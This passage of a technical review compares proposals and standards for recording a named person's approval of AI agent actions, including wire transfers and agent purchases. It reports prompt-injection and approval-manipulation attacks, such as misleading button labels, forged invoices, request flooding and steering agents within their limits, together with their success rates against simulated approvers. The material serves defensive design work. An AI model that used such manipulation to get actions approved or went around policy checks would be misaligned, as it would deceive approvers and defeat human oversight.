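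The card made no difference to a simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was shown. The attack still succeeded 54% of the time, and fell to 5% only when the researchers removed the explanation. The language models, by contrast, did about equally well with and without the explanation. Schrock's format lets an agent explain its request in up to 280 characters. The app must label this text as unverified, but leaving it out may be safer for approvers who tend to trust the agent.

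Across 23 attack examples, the language models caught 30% when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text. A simulated approver approved 20% of attacks when cards showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% for full cards, because the shorter cards did not show an extra recipient or altered message.

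Even with the gateway and limits on the number of requests, an agent that sent many requests got a harmful one approved 45% to 60% of the time. A separate phone brought no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own machine, but none of the tests attacked that display.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar card for agents that operate a web browser. A malicious page can label a button "Save draft" when clicking it transfers money. The paper's software reads the form behind the button and displays the real recipient and amount in a part of the browser that the page cannot alter. When the request leaves the browser, the software compares it with what the user approved.

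Tests of the card covered 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks. The attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without any confirmation, in 72% when the confirmation repeated the button's label, and in none with the card. Agents completed 78% of the ordinary tasks with the card and 80% without any confirmation.

The simulated approver refused every card that the software had flagged as risky, so the zero result shows that the flagging worked, not how often people would catch the attacks. Most of the evidence also comes from two of the five models in the main test, which supplied 248 of the 293 trials. An outside auditor has no signature to verify because the approver does not sign anything.

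*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) combines a person's approval with proof of which agent is acting. A separate program keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs routine requests under a mandate. For a high-risk action, it sends a summary to the approver's phone. The approver's passkey then signs a hash that covers the action, a single-use challenge from the service and a counter.

The service first checks the agent's credential and confirms that the request names the right service. It then checks the challenge, the signature, the counter, the mandate, the hardware's security level and the person's approval. A counter that fails to rise suggests someone has copied the agent's key, so the service revokes the key. The signed data does not record what the phone displayed, so the service cannot check that the summary was accurate. The design dates from November 2026, and Ganesan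 has not built a full implementation or reported any tests.

### What a valid record does not prove

Even when a record passes every check, knowing who really signed it depends on how the company enrolled the key. Schrock wants the company, not the approval service, to control the directory of approvers. If only the service has signed the directory, verifiers should treat the approvals as the service's own claim.

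The record also does not prove that Chen understood the wire. Schrock suggests that companies track how quickly approvers sign, because very short times are a sign that nobody is reading. Companies can also run drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the screen does not match the action being approved.

The approval may also be unlawful or outside Chen's powers. *Provable Authority* points out that approval cannot make up for a lack of authority. Chen could be acting under threat, or the two approvers could be stealing the money together. The record would then help investigators identify who signed, but it would not have stopped the payment.

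The record does not prove that the bank sent the money either. The bundle exists before the payment, and the later receipt shows only that the engine used up the approval, after which the wire could still fail at the next bank.

Finally, someone who steals Chen's key can sign a new approval and backdate it. To rule this out, an auditor needs independent evidence of timing, such as a signed copy of the log from before the theft.

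### Rival proposals

Many groups are designing records of what agents do, but most leave others to define the record of human approval. *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) lists eleven documents that reserve a place for the approval without defining its contents. Several other proposals address the approval itself.

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposed a signed confirmation carried inside existing agent protocols. It also lets people give information to a tool without revealing it to the agent. Schrock notes that the draft left the signature format undecided. The draft expired in April 2026.

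In *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), the agent signs a request, and each approver then signs it with a separate key. The request lists the permitted approvers, how many of them must sign and what happens if nobody answers. A compromised agent could propose lenient terms, so the executing system needs its own policy to check them against. The draft's sample request for a supplier payout omits the amount and the payee, so an approver would need more information.

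*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) focuses more on pausing the agent than on the signed record. A controller outside the agent contacts a list of people in order and blocks changes until a person decides. The person can approve the action, stop it, or approve it with conditions. In one example, a doctor approves the next round of chemotherapy but specifies when it may happen. In Schrock's format, a condition that changed the action would require a new action object and new signatures.

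The Human Approval and Presence Specification is meant to connect proof that a live person is present with approval of a particular action. Tsipursky calls it emerging but does not name its author or explain its rules.

| Proposal | Author | Status | Distinctive choice | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization receipts | Schrock | Individual draft, revision 12, August 2026; expires February 2027 | Approvers sign the exact action, and outsiders can check the record offline | The request expires and nobody can revive it |
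| CHEQ | Rosenberg and colleagues | Individual draft, revision 00, October 2025; expired | Confirmation travels inside existing agent protocols | The abstract gives no rule |
| counter-sign | Kumaresan | Individual draft, revision 00, July 2026; expires January 2027 | Each request states its own default outcome | The default applies and produces a signed receipt; both examples reject the action |
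| Human Escalation Mechanism | Sato | Individual draft, revision 07, September 2026; expires March 2027 | A controller pauses the agent and contacts people in order | A preset rule applies; if the list runs out, the controller suspends or ends the session |
| Human Approval and Presence Specification | Not named by Tsipursky | "Emerging", according to Tsipursky | Ties proof of a live person to a particular action | Tsipursky gives no rule |

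None of the four individual drafts has any standing as a standard. The IETF's document tracker lists Schrock's draft with no stream, which means no part of the organisation has taken it on for publication. A bank that adopts one of these formats today can't assume that other banks will support it or that the next revision will be compatible. Version 0.2 of Kumaresan's format, for example, rejects all version 0.1 receipts because a compromised approval service could have forged them.

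The proposals also differ on what should happen when no one answers a request. Schrock argues that a missing approval must never count as consent, while Kumaresan makes the outcome a setting in each request. Rejection is the safer default for the $2.4 million wire, because the company can ask again. It is less safe when delay causes harm, such as when an agent asks to shut down an overheating pump. For such actions, the company has to choose the default in advance.

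## What do existing identity standards cover and leave out?

Jordan Chen's company may not need any of these new formats. Many companies already run an authorization server, and the bodies behind OAuth and OpenID have published extensions for single transactions, fresh logins and approval by phone. Each solves part of the problem of authorizing the $2.4 million wire.

### Putting the wire into the token

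An ordinary OAuth scope such as "initiate payments" has no field for an amount. Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, adds a structured field for details like this. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) attributes the extension to concern about the fixed, coarse scopes in traditional tokens.

For the wire, the treasury agent would send the authorization server an entry listing the type of action, amount, currency and beneficiary's account. The server would prompt Chen to consent to those details, then issue a token containing them. The payment engine would compare the token with the queued wire and reject the wire if its amount or account differed.

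If the server builds its consent page from the same entry, the agent can't describe one payment to Chen and obtain a token for another. But the agent still writes the entry, so Chen has to notice if it contains a thief's account number. The entry may also travel through Chen's browser, where malicious software could alter it. To guard against this, a company has to sign the request or send it directly to the server.

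Each service defines its own types of entry, so one bank's payment entry may lack a field that another bank requires. The extension also doesn't make tokens single-use, so the payment engine has to keep its own list of used tokens.

Dual control, which requires two people to approve an action, is also missing. An OAuth grant comes from one person, so the server would have to collect two consents and count them under its own rules. Gazitt (2026), in *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance*, observes that many OAuth specifications have the server decide whether to issue a token, and that each leaves the decision to local policy. A bank that receives the token has no standard way to learn whether the company's policy required one approver or two.

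### Asking for a fresh login

Step-up authentication, an IETF standard (RFC 9470), deals with a login that is too weak or too old for the request. Suppose Chen logged in with a password at 9 a.m. and the wire reaches the payment engine at 5 p.m. The engine rejects the token with a standard error that lists the login requirements, such as using a security key within the last five minutes. The agent forwards these requirements to the authorization server, Chen logs in again, and the new token records the method and time of that login.

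This helps against someone who has stolen Chen's password or sat down at Chen's unlocked laptop. It doesn't show that Chen approved the wire, because the new token only proves a login and would be just as valid for a payment to a thief. A company would need to combine it with Rich Authorization Requests to establish both that Chen was recently present and what Chen agreed to.

### Reaching the approver's phone

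OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) covers cases where the person who must consent isn't using the device that makes the request. Typically, a call-centre clerk needs a caller to confirm their identity. The same situation arises if Chen is in a meeting when the agent proposes the wire transfer.

The agent sends the authorization server a request that identifies Chen, for instance by email address, and may include a short message. The server replies with a reference number and sends a notification to Chen's phone, where Chen approves or refuses the request. If Chen approves, the agent uses the reference number to collect a token. The agent never handles Chen's password or keys.

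With CIBA alone, the short message shown to the approver comes from the agent's side, so it could read "Pay stationery invoice" while the token allows any payment. Kodathala and colleagues found that simulated approvers often missed attacks when they saw only the agent's description. RFC 9396 allows a company to send the structured payment entry through CIBA, so the phone can show the real amount and account.

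The request also identifies who should be asked for approval. A manipulated agent could pick an employee who approves everything, so the server must use its own policy to determine who may approve a wire of this size.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend CIBA for human approval but concede that it fits poorly when confirmation is needed in the middle of a task, because only the client can start the process. In the treasury, the client is the agent. By the time the payment engine finds that the wire needs approval, the agent may have matched the invoice and begun a batch of payments. The engine can't use CIBA to contact Chen itself, so it has to refuse the wire and rely on the agent to start a CIBA request. CIBA also has no rules for pausing the batch or resuming it afterwards. Kasselman and colleagues think this may need further specification.

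### Carrying the details between systems

Before a wire transfer leaves the company, it may pass through separate programs for fraud screening, accounting and payment. If each program forwards the agent's access token to the next, a thief could steal the token from any of them.

Transaction Tokens, a specification from the IETF's OAuth working group, replaces the access token inside the receiving system. Kasselman and colleagues describe the system exchanging it for a short-lived token that contains the amount, the caller's identity and a unique transaction number. Someone who finds this token in a log can't raise the amount or use it for another payment.

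These tokens protect the wire transfer after the decision to allow it. They don't show that a person made that decision, because the system would issue the same kind of token for a transfer that nobody had reviewed.

They also work inside one organisation. To reach a bank with its own authorization server, the agent exchanges its token for a grant from the company's server and presents that grant to the bank's server, which issues its own token. The bank has to trust the company's server because it receives nothing that Chen signed.

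### A question in the agent's own window

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. Its elicitation feature lets a tool pause and request input from the user through the agent's software. For example, a payment tool could request confirmation before sending $2.4 million to a particular account, and the software would return the user's acceptance, refusal or cancellation.

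The reply reaches the tool as ordinary data without the user's signature, so the tool can't distinguish Chen's click from a colleague's click at Chen's desk or a reply fabricated by compromised software. NIST also warns that an agent could use elicitation to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol warns developers not to request sensitive information this way.

Kasselman and colleagues don't count such a click as authorization. They want the agent to turn it into a request to the authorization server, for instance through CIBA, before it accesses anything protected. The server can then refuse the request or ask the user directly.

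Chen might click "yes" in the treasury software and then get the same question by phone, where only the phone answer counts. A company could reasonably drop the first question for large wire transfers, because it adds no evidence and NIST already warns of approval fatigue.

### From "no" to "not yet"

The Authorization API from OpenID's AuthZEN working group gives software a common way to ask a policy service whether a given party may perform an action on a resource in a given context. The service normally answers yes or no. McGuinness, in *Authorization Denied Is No Longer Enough*, describes a missing response called a "requestable denial", which refuses the action but lets the software escalate the request.

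The working group's Access Request and Approval Profile, which McGuinness wrote, adds that third answer. For the wire, the process would run as follows:

1. The payment engine asks the policy service whether the agent may send $2.4 million to the new beneficiary.
2. The policy service denies the request, but marks the denial as one that an approval could change and indicates what it needs.
3. The engine submits an access request and gets back a task handle, a reference to the pending request. The agent can do other work in the meantime.
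4. Chen and the second approver decide through the company's existing approval process.
5. The engine puts the original question to the policy service again, and sends the wire only if the answer is now yes.

The final step lets the policy service factor in any changes since Chen signed, such as a freeze on the beneficiary's account.

The profile also suits approval in the middle of a task better than CIBA does. The process begins when a system refuses an action, so nobody has to predict at the start which steps will need human approval. The OpenID Foundation describes the profile as a general version of what CIBA did for approving logins.

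That generality makes it weaker proof of human authorization. The missing requirement may be an approval, a risk assessment or a written justification, and the Foundation expects that either a person or an automated governance system could supply it. A company that wants the decision to be Chen's has to say so in its policy.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the existing approval process in the fourth step. If Chen approves by clicking a button and the click is recorded in a database that an administrator can edit, the policy service will make a correct decision on weak evidence. A signed approval receipt like the one Schrock proposes could provide the missing proof of Chen's approval.

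Nick Davis, a vice president at Okta, an identity company that supports the profile, says in the Foundation's announcement that agents today work around policy boundaries in increasingly complex ways. An official way to ask for approval may make these workarounds less common, but an agent can ignore it, so the payment engine still has to refuse the wire.

Alongside the profile, the group approved a draft that defines how to translate MCP tool requests into AuthZEN queries. A gateway in front of a payment tool could use this translation to query the policy service in a standard way.

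The connection to OAuth is less settled. Brossard, Gazitt and Babeanu (2024) tried to combine AuthZEN and OAuth requests in *AuthZEN Request/Response Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, but their draft has expired. In Gazitt's 2026 draft, the authorization server consults an AuthZEN policy service before it issues a token, but this is an individual draft with no standing.

### A framework built from existing parts

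The most complete attempt to fit these parts together is the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity, Zscaler and Defakto Security. They set out to show how much existing protocols can cover, without adding new ones. The rules described here come from revision 03 (July 2026). According to the draft's status page, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, from the IETF's WIMSE group, has since replaced it.

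In this framework, every agent has exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials to prove it. The language model inside the agent must never have access to those credentials. A forged invoice with hidden instructions might still cause the model to propose a bad payment, but couldn't make it reveal the credentials. The access token identifies both the agent and the person or system it acts for.

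The framework also covers changes in circumstances. If the company disables Chen's account, its systems can send an alert through OpenID's Shared Signals Framework, and any system that receives it must stop relying on permissions that are no longer valid. These alerts could supply some of the current information that Schrock's format needs but can't contain, such as whether a key is still valid.

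The audit rules are weaker on approval. Systems must keep tamper-evident logs that record the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and a number that links related events. The rules don't separately list the person who approved the action or what that person saw. If a treasury clerk started the agent, a log could contain every required item without mentioning Chen.

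The draft also leaves policy formats and compliance criteria to each organisation. One company could require two approvers for a large wire transfer and another could require none, and both would be following the draft.

### Ready-made products and a new protocol

IBM, Auth0 and Yubico have combined some of these parts into a product for approving agents' actions. IBM makes software for running agents, Auth0 provides an authorization server that supports CIBA, and Yubico makes hardware security keys. A key that requires a touch is useful because an agent can't touch it. But most security keys have no screen, so Chen would have to read the wire's details on a phone or laptop and trust that device to show them correctly.

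iProov, a company that sells face verification, wants stronger proof that a person was present. Its chief technology officer, Dominic Forrest, argues that a passkey alone can't show whether a human or an agent authorized something, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The company has released software for the Human Approval and Presence Specification, the project that Tsipursky called emerging, as open source. It relies on sources of proof that an agent doesn't have, such as a live face.

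Forrest's objection is strongest for passkeys stored on a computer the agent controls, and weaker for a separate key that a person has to touch.

Hardt, the editor of OAuth 2.0, has gone further and proposed a new protocol, AAuth. Many OAuth tokens work for anyone who holds them, and the software that uses them usually has to register with a server first. Under AAuth, each agent signs its requests with its own cryptographic key and can approach a service it has never dealt with before. The signatures would give the payment engine better evidence of which agent sent the wire, but they wouldn't prove that Chen approved it.

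### NIST's project

NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April on the February concept paper by Booth and colleagues. It asked about authorization, the standards that organisations already use, and how to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads.

In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, has said that most came with dozens of pages of attachments. The agency asked for responses early, whereas its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) normally begins such a project when the standards are much more mature.

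The August post, *Back to the Future*, reports NIST's finding that people commonly give agents their passwords or let agents run under the user's account on a laptop. Either practice undermines any later record of approval. If the treasury agent works under Chen's account, the company's systems may attribute the agent's actions to Chen, and checking that the agent and the approver have different identifiers is of little use. The post also notes that FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, is still early in its work on credentials for agents.

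Booth and colleagues from NIST and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, followed on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets. Each agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the agent's decisions about what to try. Its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it can't change.

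NIST intends organisations to use the tenets together. For example, to keep the treasury agent from becoming a confused deputy, a company needs clear delegation, minimal access, separate policy, and access decisions that give the same result for the same facts. Human approval is one of these safeguards.

The tenets are design advice and don't define a record that a payment engine could check. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all the tenets. It plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

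That guide is still some way from publication. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments, although the centre has released a summary of the first round. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

### How the mechanisms compare

The table rates each mechanism by what it would give the payment engine, or a later auditor, for the $2.4 million wire. "Partly" means the mechanism helps but depends on something outside it.

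| Mechanism | Exact action | Named person | One-time use | Lasting evidence | Third-party verification | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | Yes | Yes, one person | No | Partly: a signed token, if someone keeps it | Partly: the server's signature only | Partly: the server shows the details, without proof |
| Step-up authentication | No | Yes, with a recent login | No | Partly: method and time of login | Partly: the server's signature only | No |
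| CIBA alone | No | Yes, one person | No | Partly: a signed token, if someone keeps it | Partly: the server's signature only | Partly: a short message from the agent's side |
| CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests | Yes | Yes, one person | No | Partly: a signed token, if someone keeps it | Partly: the server's signature only | Partly: the phone shows the details, without proof |
| Transaction Tokens | Yes | Partly: identity copied from the earlier token | Partly: tied to one transaction and short-lived | Partly: a transaction number for the logs | No; meant for internal use | No |
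| MCP elicitation | Partly: the question can describe it | No | Partly: one answer to one question | No | No | Partly: the user sees a question, without proof |
| AuthZEN approval profile | Partly: depends on the details in the request | Partly: depends on the approval process | Partly: a fresh decision, but the policy must count uses | Partly: depends on the approval process | Partly: depends on the approval process | Partly: depends on the approval process |

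The scores for lasting evidence apply only if the server issues signed tokens. Some servers instead issue tokens that the recipient cannot interpret without asking the server what each one allows. An auditor cannot use such a token as evidence after the server has shut down.

### Are the existing parts enough?

A company could build a good approval process from these parts today. It could send the wire's details to Chen's phone through CIBA, require a security key, and have the payment engine match the resulting token to the wire and reject any reuse. It could use AuthZEN to determine when approval is needed and to check the policy again afterwards.

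Many specialists think such combinations are the right way forward. Galluzzo says that more of the people who responded to NIST favor evolutionary standards than revolutionary ones. Kasselman and colleagues argue that separate efforts often reinvent existing mechanisms and risk creating incompatible systems. New formats also bring new mistakes. Kumaresan found that version 0.1 of counter-sign allowed forged receipts.

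The argument is convincing where one company runs the agent, the authorization server and the payment engine. Chen's company already trusts its own server, so it gains little from checking Chen's signature separately. It can track used tokens and check for both approvers in its own software.

It is weaker between organisations, where the bank can rely only on the server's signature in a dispute. None of the mechanisms in the table requires the approver's signature on the exact action, a common rule for counting two approvers, or evidence of what the approver's screen showed. A company can add all three, but the bank would have to agree to the same additions.

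Supporters of the existing standards also accept that some work remains. In a submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the identity systems that agents depend on as still maturing in their use and deployment. Rosomakho and Campbell, who were among those seeking to avoid new protocols, also proposed the OAuth challenge for single transactions. The challenge would close the timing gap that CIBA leaves, but the bank would still depend on the authorization server.

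## How do payment standards record what a customer authorized?

Since September 2019, European banks have had to tie a customer's approval to one exact payment. Payment companies are now trying to extend this approach to purchases that an AI agent makes while the customer is away, where the customer gives approval before the exact payment is known.

### Dynamic linking

The European rule is Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, titled "Dynamic linking". When a customer pays remotely, the bank must usually check at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). This check generates an authentication code, and Article 5 sets four conditions for it:

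1. The customer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to that amount and payee.
3. The code that the bank accepts matches the amount and payee the customer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code.

The bank must also protect the displayed details from tampering throughout the process. This requirement has the same aim as display binding in Schrock's format, but the bank doesn't have to produce evidence of the display that an outsider could check.

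The code covers only the amount and the payee, so it is still valid if a shop charges the agreed €94 and ships the wrong shoes. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees. On a literal reading of that rule, the code would still be valid if someone swapped the amounts due to two suppliers in the same batch.

### A payment dialog the shop can't alter

Secure Payment Confirmation, from the web standards body W3C, is one way to meet these conditions in a browser. The shop's page requests a payment dialog, which the browser itself draws, showing the payee, the amount and the card. The customer approves with a passkey. The browser then adds the same details and a single-use challenge to the data that the passkey signs. The bank checks the signature against the key it enrolled and compares the signed details with the payment it is about to make.

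An ordinary passkey login doesn't include payment details in the signed data, so a dishonest page could show one price and charge another. With Secure Payment Confirmation, the page controls neither the dialog nor the signed details. The bank still has to trust the browser to display those details accurately.

W3C published the specification as a Candidate Recommendation in June 2023, inviting browser makers to implement it before it can become a full standard. Chrome supports it, but a bank can't assume that every customer's browser does.

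### When the customer is away

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a pair of sold-out running shoes for under $100 when they are back in stock. There is no final price yet, and perhaps no chosen shop, so a bank can't generate a code specific to either.

If Chen's bank were in the EU, one of several imperfect options would be to ask Chen to approve the payment when the shoes reappear. That would satisfy Article 5, but the shoes might sell out again while Chen is asleep.

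The purchase looks more like a payment that Chen started than one the shoe shop started, because the agent works for Chen and Chen has no agreement with the shop. The bank could instead treat it like a gym membership fee, which the merchant charges without the customer's involvement. EU rules require strong authentication for setting up that kind of arrangement but not for each later charge.

The bank could also use an exemption. A provider with a fraud rate of 0.13% or less on remote card payments may skip strong authentication for payments of up to €100 that it judges low-risk. The payment for the shoes could qualify, but the exemption would provide no evidence of what Chen wanted.

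The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. The European Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation in June 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The Commission's proposal kept dynamic linking and wrote into law a treatment of merchant-initiated payments much like the one in the European Banking Authority's guidance on the current rules. It left the technical details to the Authority. The 2023 text has no separate category for a purchase by the customer's own software agent, so the shoe purchase would still have to fit one of the existing categories.

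### What AP2 records

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the original design, in which a customer signed an Intent Mandate with general instructions and then a Cart Mandate for a specific purchase. The roadmap for AP2 version 0.1 focused on card payments with the customer present.

Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added what Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* calls "Human Not Present" payments, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. It also reorganised the records. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a Checkout Mandate now covers what the customer is buying and a Payment Mandate covers how they are paying.

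Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a later purchase, while a closed mandate authorizes one finalized purchase. AP2 uses "mandate" more broadly than Nelson does, because a closed mandate signed by the customer approves one exact action.

| Record | Contents | Recipient | Signer if the customer is present | Signer if the customer is away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Items, price and terms | Agent | Merchant | Merchant |
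| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable items and merchants | Merchant | Not used | Customer |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The checkout and its hash | Merchant | Customer | Agent |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on amount, payee, card and date | Wallet, card network and payment processor | Not used | Customer |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Exact amount, payee and card, and the checkout's hash | Wallet, card network and payment processor | Customer | Agent |

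"Wallet" here means what AP2 calls the credential provider, the service that holds the customer's card details and releases them for a purchase. After each attempted purchase, the merchant and the payment processor also return signed receipts that record whether they accepted it.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model, including the customer's own agent, as a potential attacker. The agent may draft a mandate, but a "trusted surface" has to display it and obtain the customer's consent. The surface could be a banking app, a browser or part of the agent's own application, as long as it runs ordinary code and no language model. An open mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

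In one version of the design, a card issuer or another trusted body gives the customer a credential, and the customer's device signs the authorization with its key. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs on its own servers after its app has obtained consent. The second version is easier to set up, but the signature proves only that the company reports having obtained consent.

### Buying the shoes with Chen present

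Suppose the shoes come back at $94 including delivery, and Chen is using the agent at the time. The purchase runs as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout listing the shoes, the size and the total.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. Chen reads the details and approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with Chen's key.
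4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to Chen's wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks the mandate and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout before it takes the money.

This comes close to dynamic linking, since Chen has seen the amount and the payee, and the signature covers both, along with the basket. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that a traditional online checkout can often replace this process, because the customer approves the final purchase anyway.

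### Buying the shoes with Chen away

If Chen will be away when the agent makes the purchase, Chen approves it in advance. The agent repeats back what it understood, and the trusted surface shows Chen the open mandates. These allow the agent to buy one pair of the shoes in size 9, from either of two named shops, for at most $99.99 on a particular card. Chen approves the mandates with a fingerprint and leaves.

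Three days later, one shop has the shoes for $94 and signs a checkout. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends each recipient the matching pair of open and closed mandates, so the recipient can compare the purchase with Chen's limits.

| Check | Who makes it | Chen present | Chen away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Shop and wallet | Chen's signature on the closed mandates | Chen's signature on the open mandates, and the agent's on the closed ones |
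| Basket | Shop | Hash matches the latest checkout it signed | Same |
| Shoes and quantity | Shop | Chen approved the exact basket | Item number is on Chen's list, and the basket holds one pair |
| Payee | Wallet and network | Chen approved this shop | Shop is on Chen's list |
| Price | Wallet and network | Chen approved $94 | $94 is within Chen's limit |
| Card | Wallet and network | Chen approved this card | Card is on Chen's list |
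| Expiry | Shop, wallet and network | Mandates are still valid | Open and closed mandates are still valid |
| Link between payment and basket | Payment processor | Token belongs to this checkout | Same, and the checkout falls under Chen's open mandate |
| Stock | Shop | Its own inventory | Same |
| Funds and fraud | Card issuer | Its usual checks; it may ask Chen to authenticate | Same, though Chen would have to come back |

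AP2 doesn't give the card issuer its own list of mandate checks. If the issuer also runs the customer's wallet, it makes all the wallet's checks. An issuer that doesn't run the wallet may receive the Payment Mandate or a signal that an agent was involved, and it decides whether to approve the payment much as it would for any other card purchase.

These checks would stop several mistakes. If the agent chose size 10, the shop would find that the item number wasn't on Chen's list. If a malicious web page lured the agent to a fake shop, the wallet would refuse to pay it. If delivery raised the total to $103, the payment would exceed the limit. A merchant or wallet that can't evaluate one of the limits must reject the purchase, but it can ask for Chen to come back and approve the final basket.

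AP2 puts the $100 limit in the Payment Mandate, so the shop can't check it from the Checkout Mandate. This protects Chen, because a shop that knew the limit could charge $99 for shoes it would otherwise sell for $94. But enforcing the limit then depends on the wallet and the network doing their checks.

### What could still go wrong

A manipulated agent can still make a poor purchase within the limits. If the second approved shop sells the same shoes for $80, an attacker could steer the agent to the $94 pair, and every check would pass. AP2 is designed to cap such losses rather than prevent them.

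The agent could also buy the shoes twice, once from each shop, and each shop would see a valid order for one pair. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. But AP2 treats the agent as untrusted, so developers have to enforce this rule in ordinary code that the language model can't influence. Wallets, networks and processors may also reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

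The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount limit in cents, and one example correctly gives $200 as 20000. Another gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet that read 20000 as dollars would allow a $20,000 purchase. Developers can fix this easily, provided they all use the same unit.

The agent's closed mandate is specific to one amount and one payee, and any change invalidates it, which is similar to what the last three conditions of Article 5 require. But the agent signed that mandate, and Chen never saw the $94 amount. Regulators would have to decide whether a limit of $99.99 and a list of two shops count as awareness of "the amount" and "the payee".

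AP2's published samples use simulated payment companies, so they show that the messages work together but not how well the checks would withstand real fraud.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and announced it in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes it as linking the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase in a shared record for settling disputes.

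Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a version 0.1 draft, builds this record in layers. Each layer names the key that must sign the next.

| Layer | Signer | Contents | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wallet or other credential provider | Customer's identity, last four digits of the card, and the key on the customer's device | About a year |
| 2, customer present | Customer's device | Final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
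| 2, customer away | Customer's device | Limits on the purchase, and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, customer away | Agent | Final payment for the network, and final basket for the merchant | About five minutes |

If Chen is present, the record has only two layers, and the agent just forwards it. If Chen is away, the agent adds a third layer when it finds the shoes. The network and the shop each receive half of that layer, and a shared hash shows that the halves belong to the same purchase. If the shoes took six weeks to come back in stock, Chen's 30-day limits would have expired and Chen would have to sign again.

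The shop can trace the agent's signature to the key that Chen's device approved, and Chen's signature to the key that the credential provider vouched for. This is better evidence than a signature from the agent's provider alone. But as with Schrock's format, the chain is only as reliable as the enrolment that tied the device key to Chen.

Software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant. The draft treats descriptions such as brand, colour and size as information only, so an instruction to buy "comfortable blue running shoes" would be recorded but not enforceable. Chen would need to approve particular item numbers to be sure of the size.

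Verifiable Intent and AP2 both use selective disclosure, which lets the agent show each party only the parts of a signed record that it needs to check. In the record, hashes of the private details combined with random data replace those details, much as they can replace account numbers in Schrock's format.

In the shoe purchase, the first shop would learn that it was on Chen's list without learning the second shop's name. The network would see the payment limits but not necessarily the contents of the basket. In a dispute, someone could combine the two sets of records and use the shared hash to confirm that they match. AP2 also allows decoy hashes, so that a recipient can't count the hashes to work out how many other options Chen approved.

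The draft does not cover dispute resolution or customer enrolment. It mentions the EU's authentication rules for information only and does not claim to comply with them.

In an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the author accepts that Verifiable Intent can authorize an action and tie that authorization to the agent, but argues that it also fails to tie the action to conditions at the time the agent acts. For instance, Chen's limits could still be valid on the day a shop stops honouring refunds. The final policy check in Schrock's format is meant to catch such changes.

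### FIDO's two working groups

Google and Mastercard have handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that two groups would do the work. The Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group covers how people delegate actions to agents and how services recognise those agents. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from the two designs.

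Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes the two designs as complementary, with AP2 defining how people express consent and pass it on, and Verifiable Intent defining how others verify it. But the drafts overlap. Both define signed limits, agent keys and a final record for each purchase, so the group will have to choose between two versions of some fields or reconcile them.

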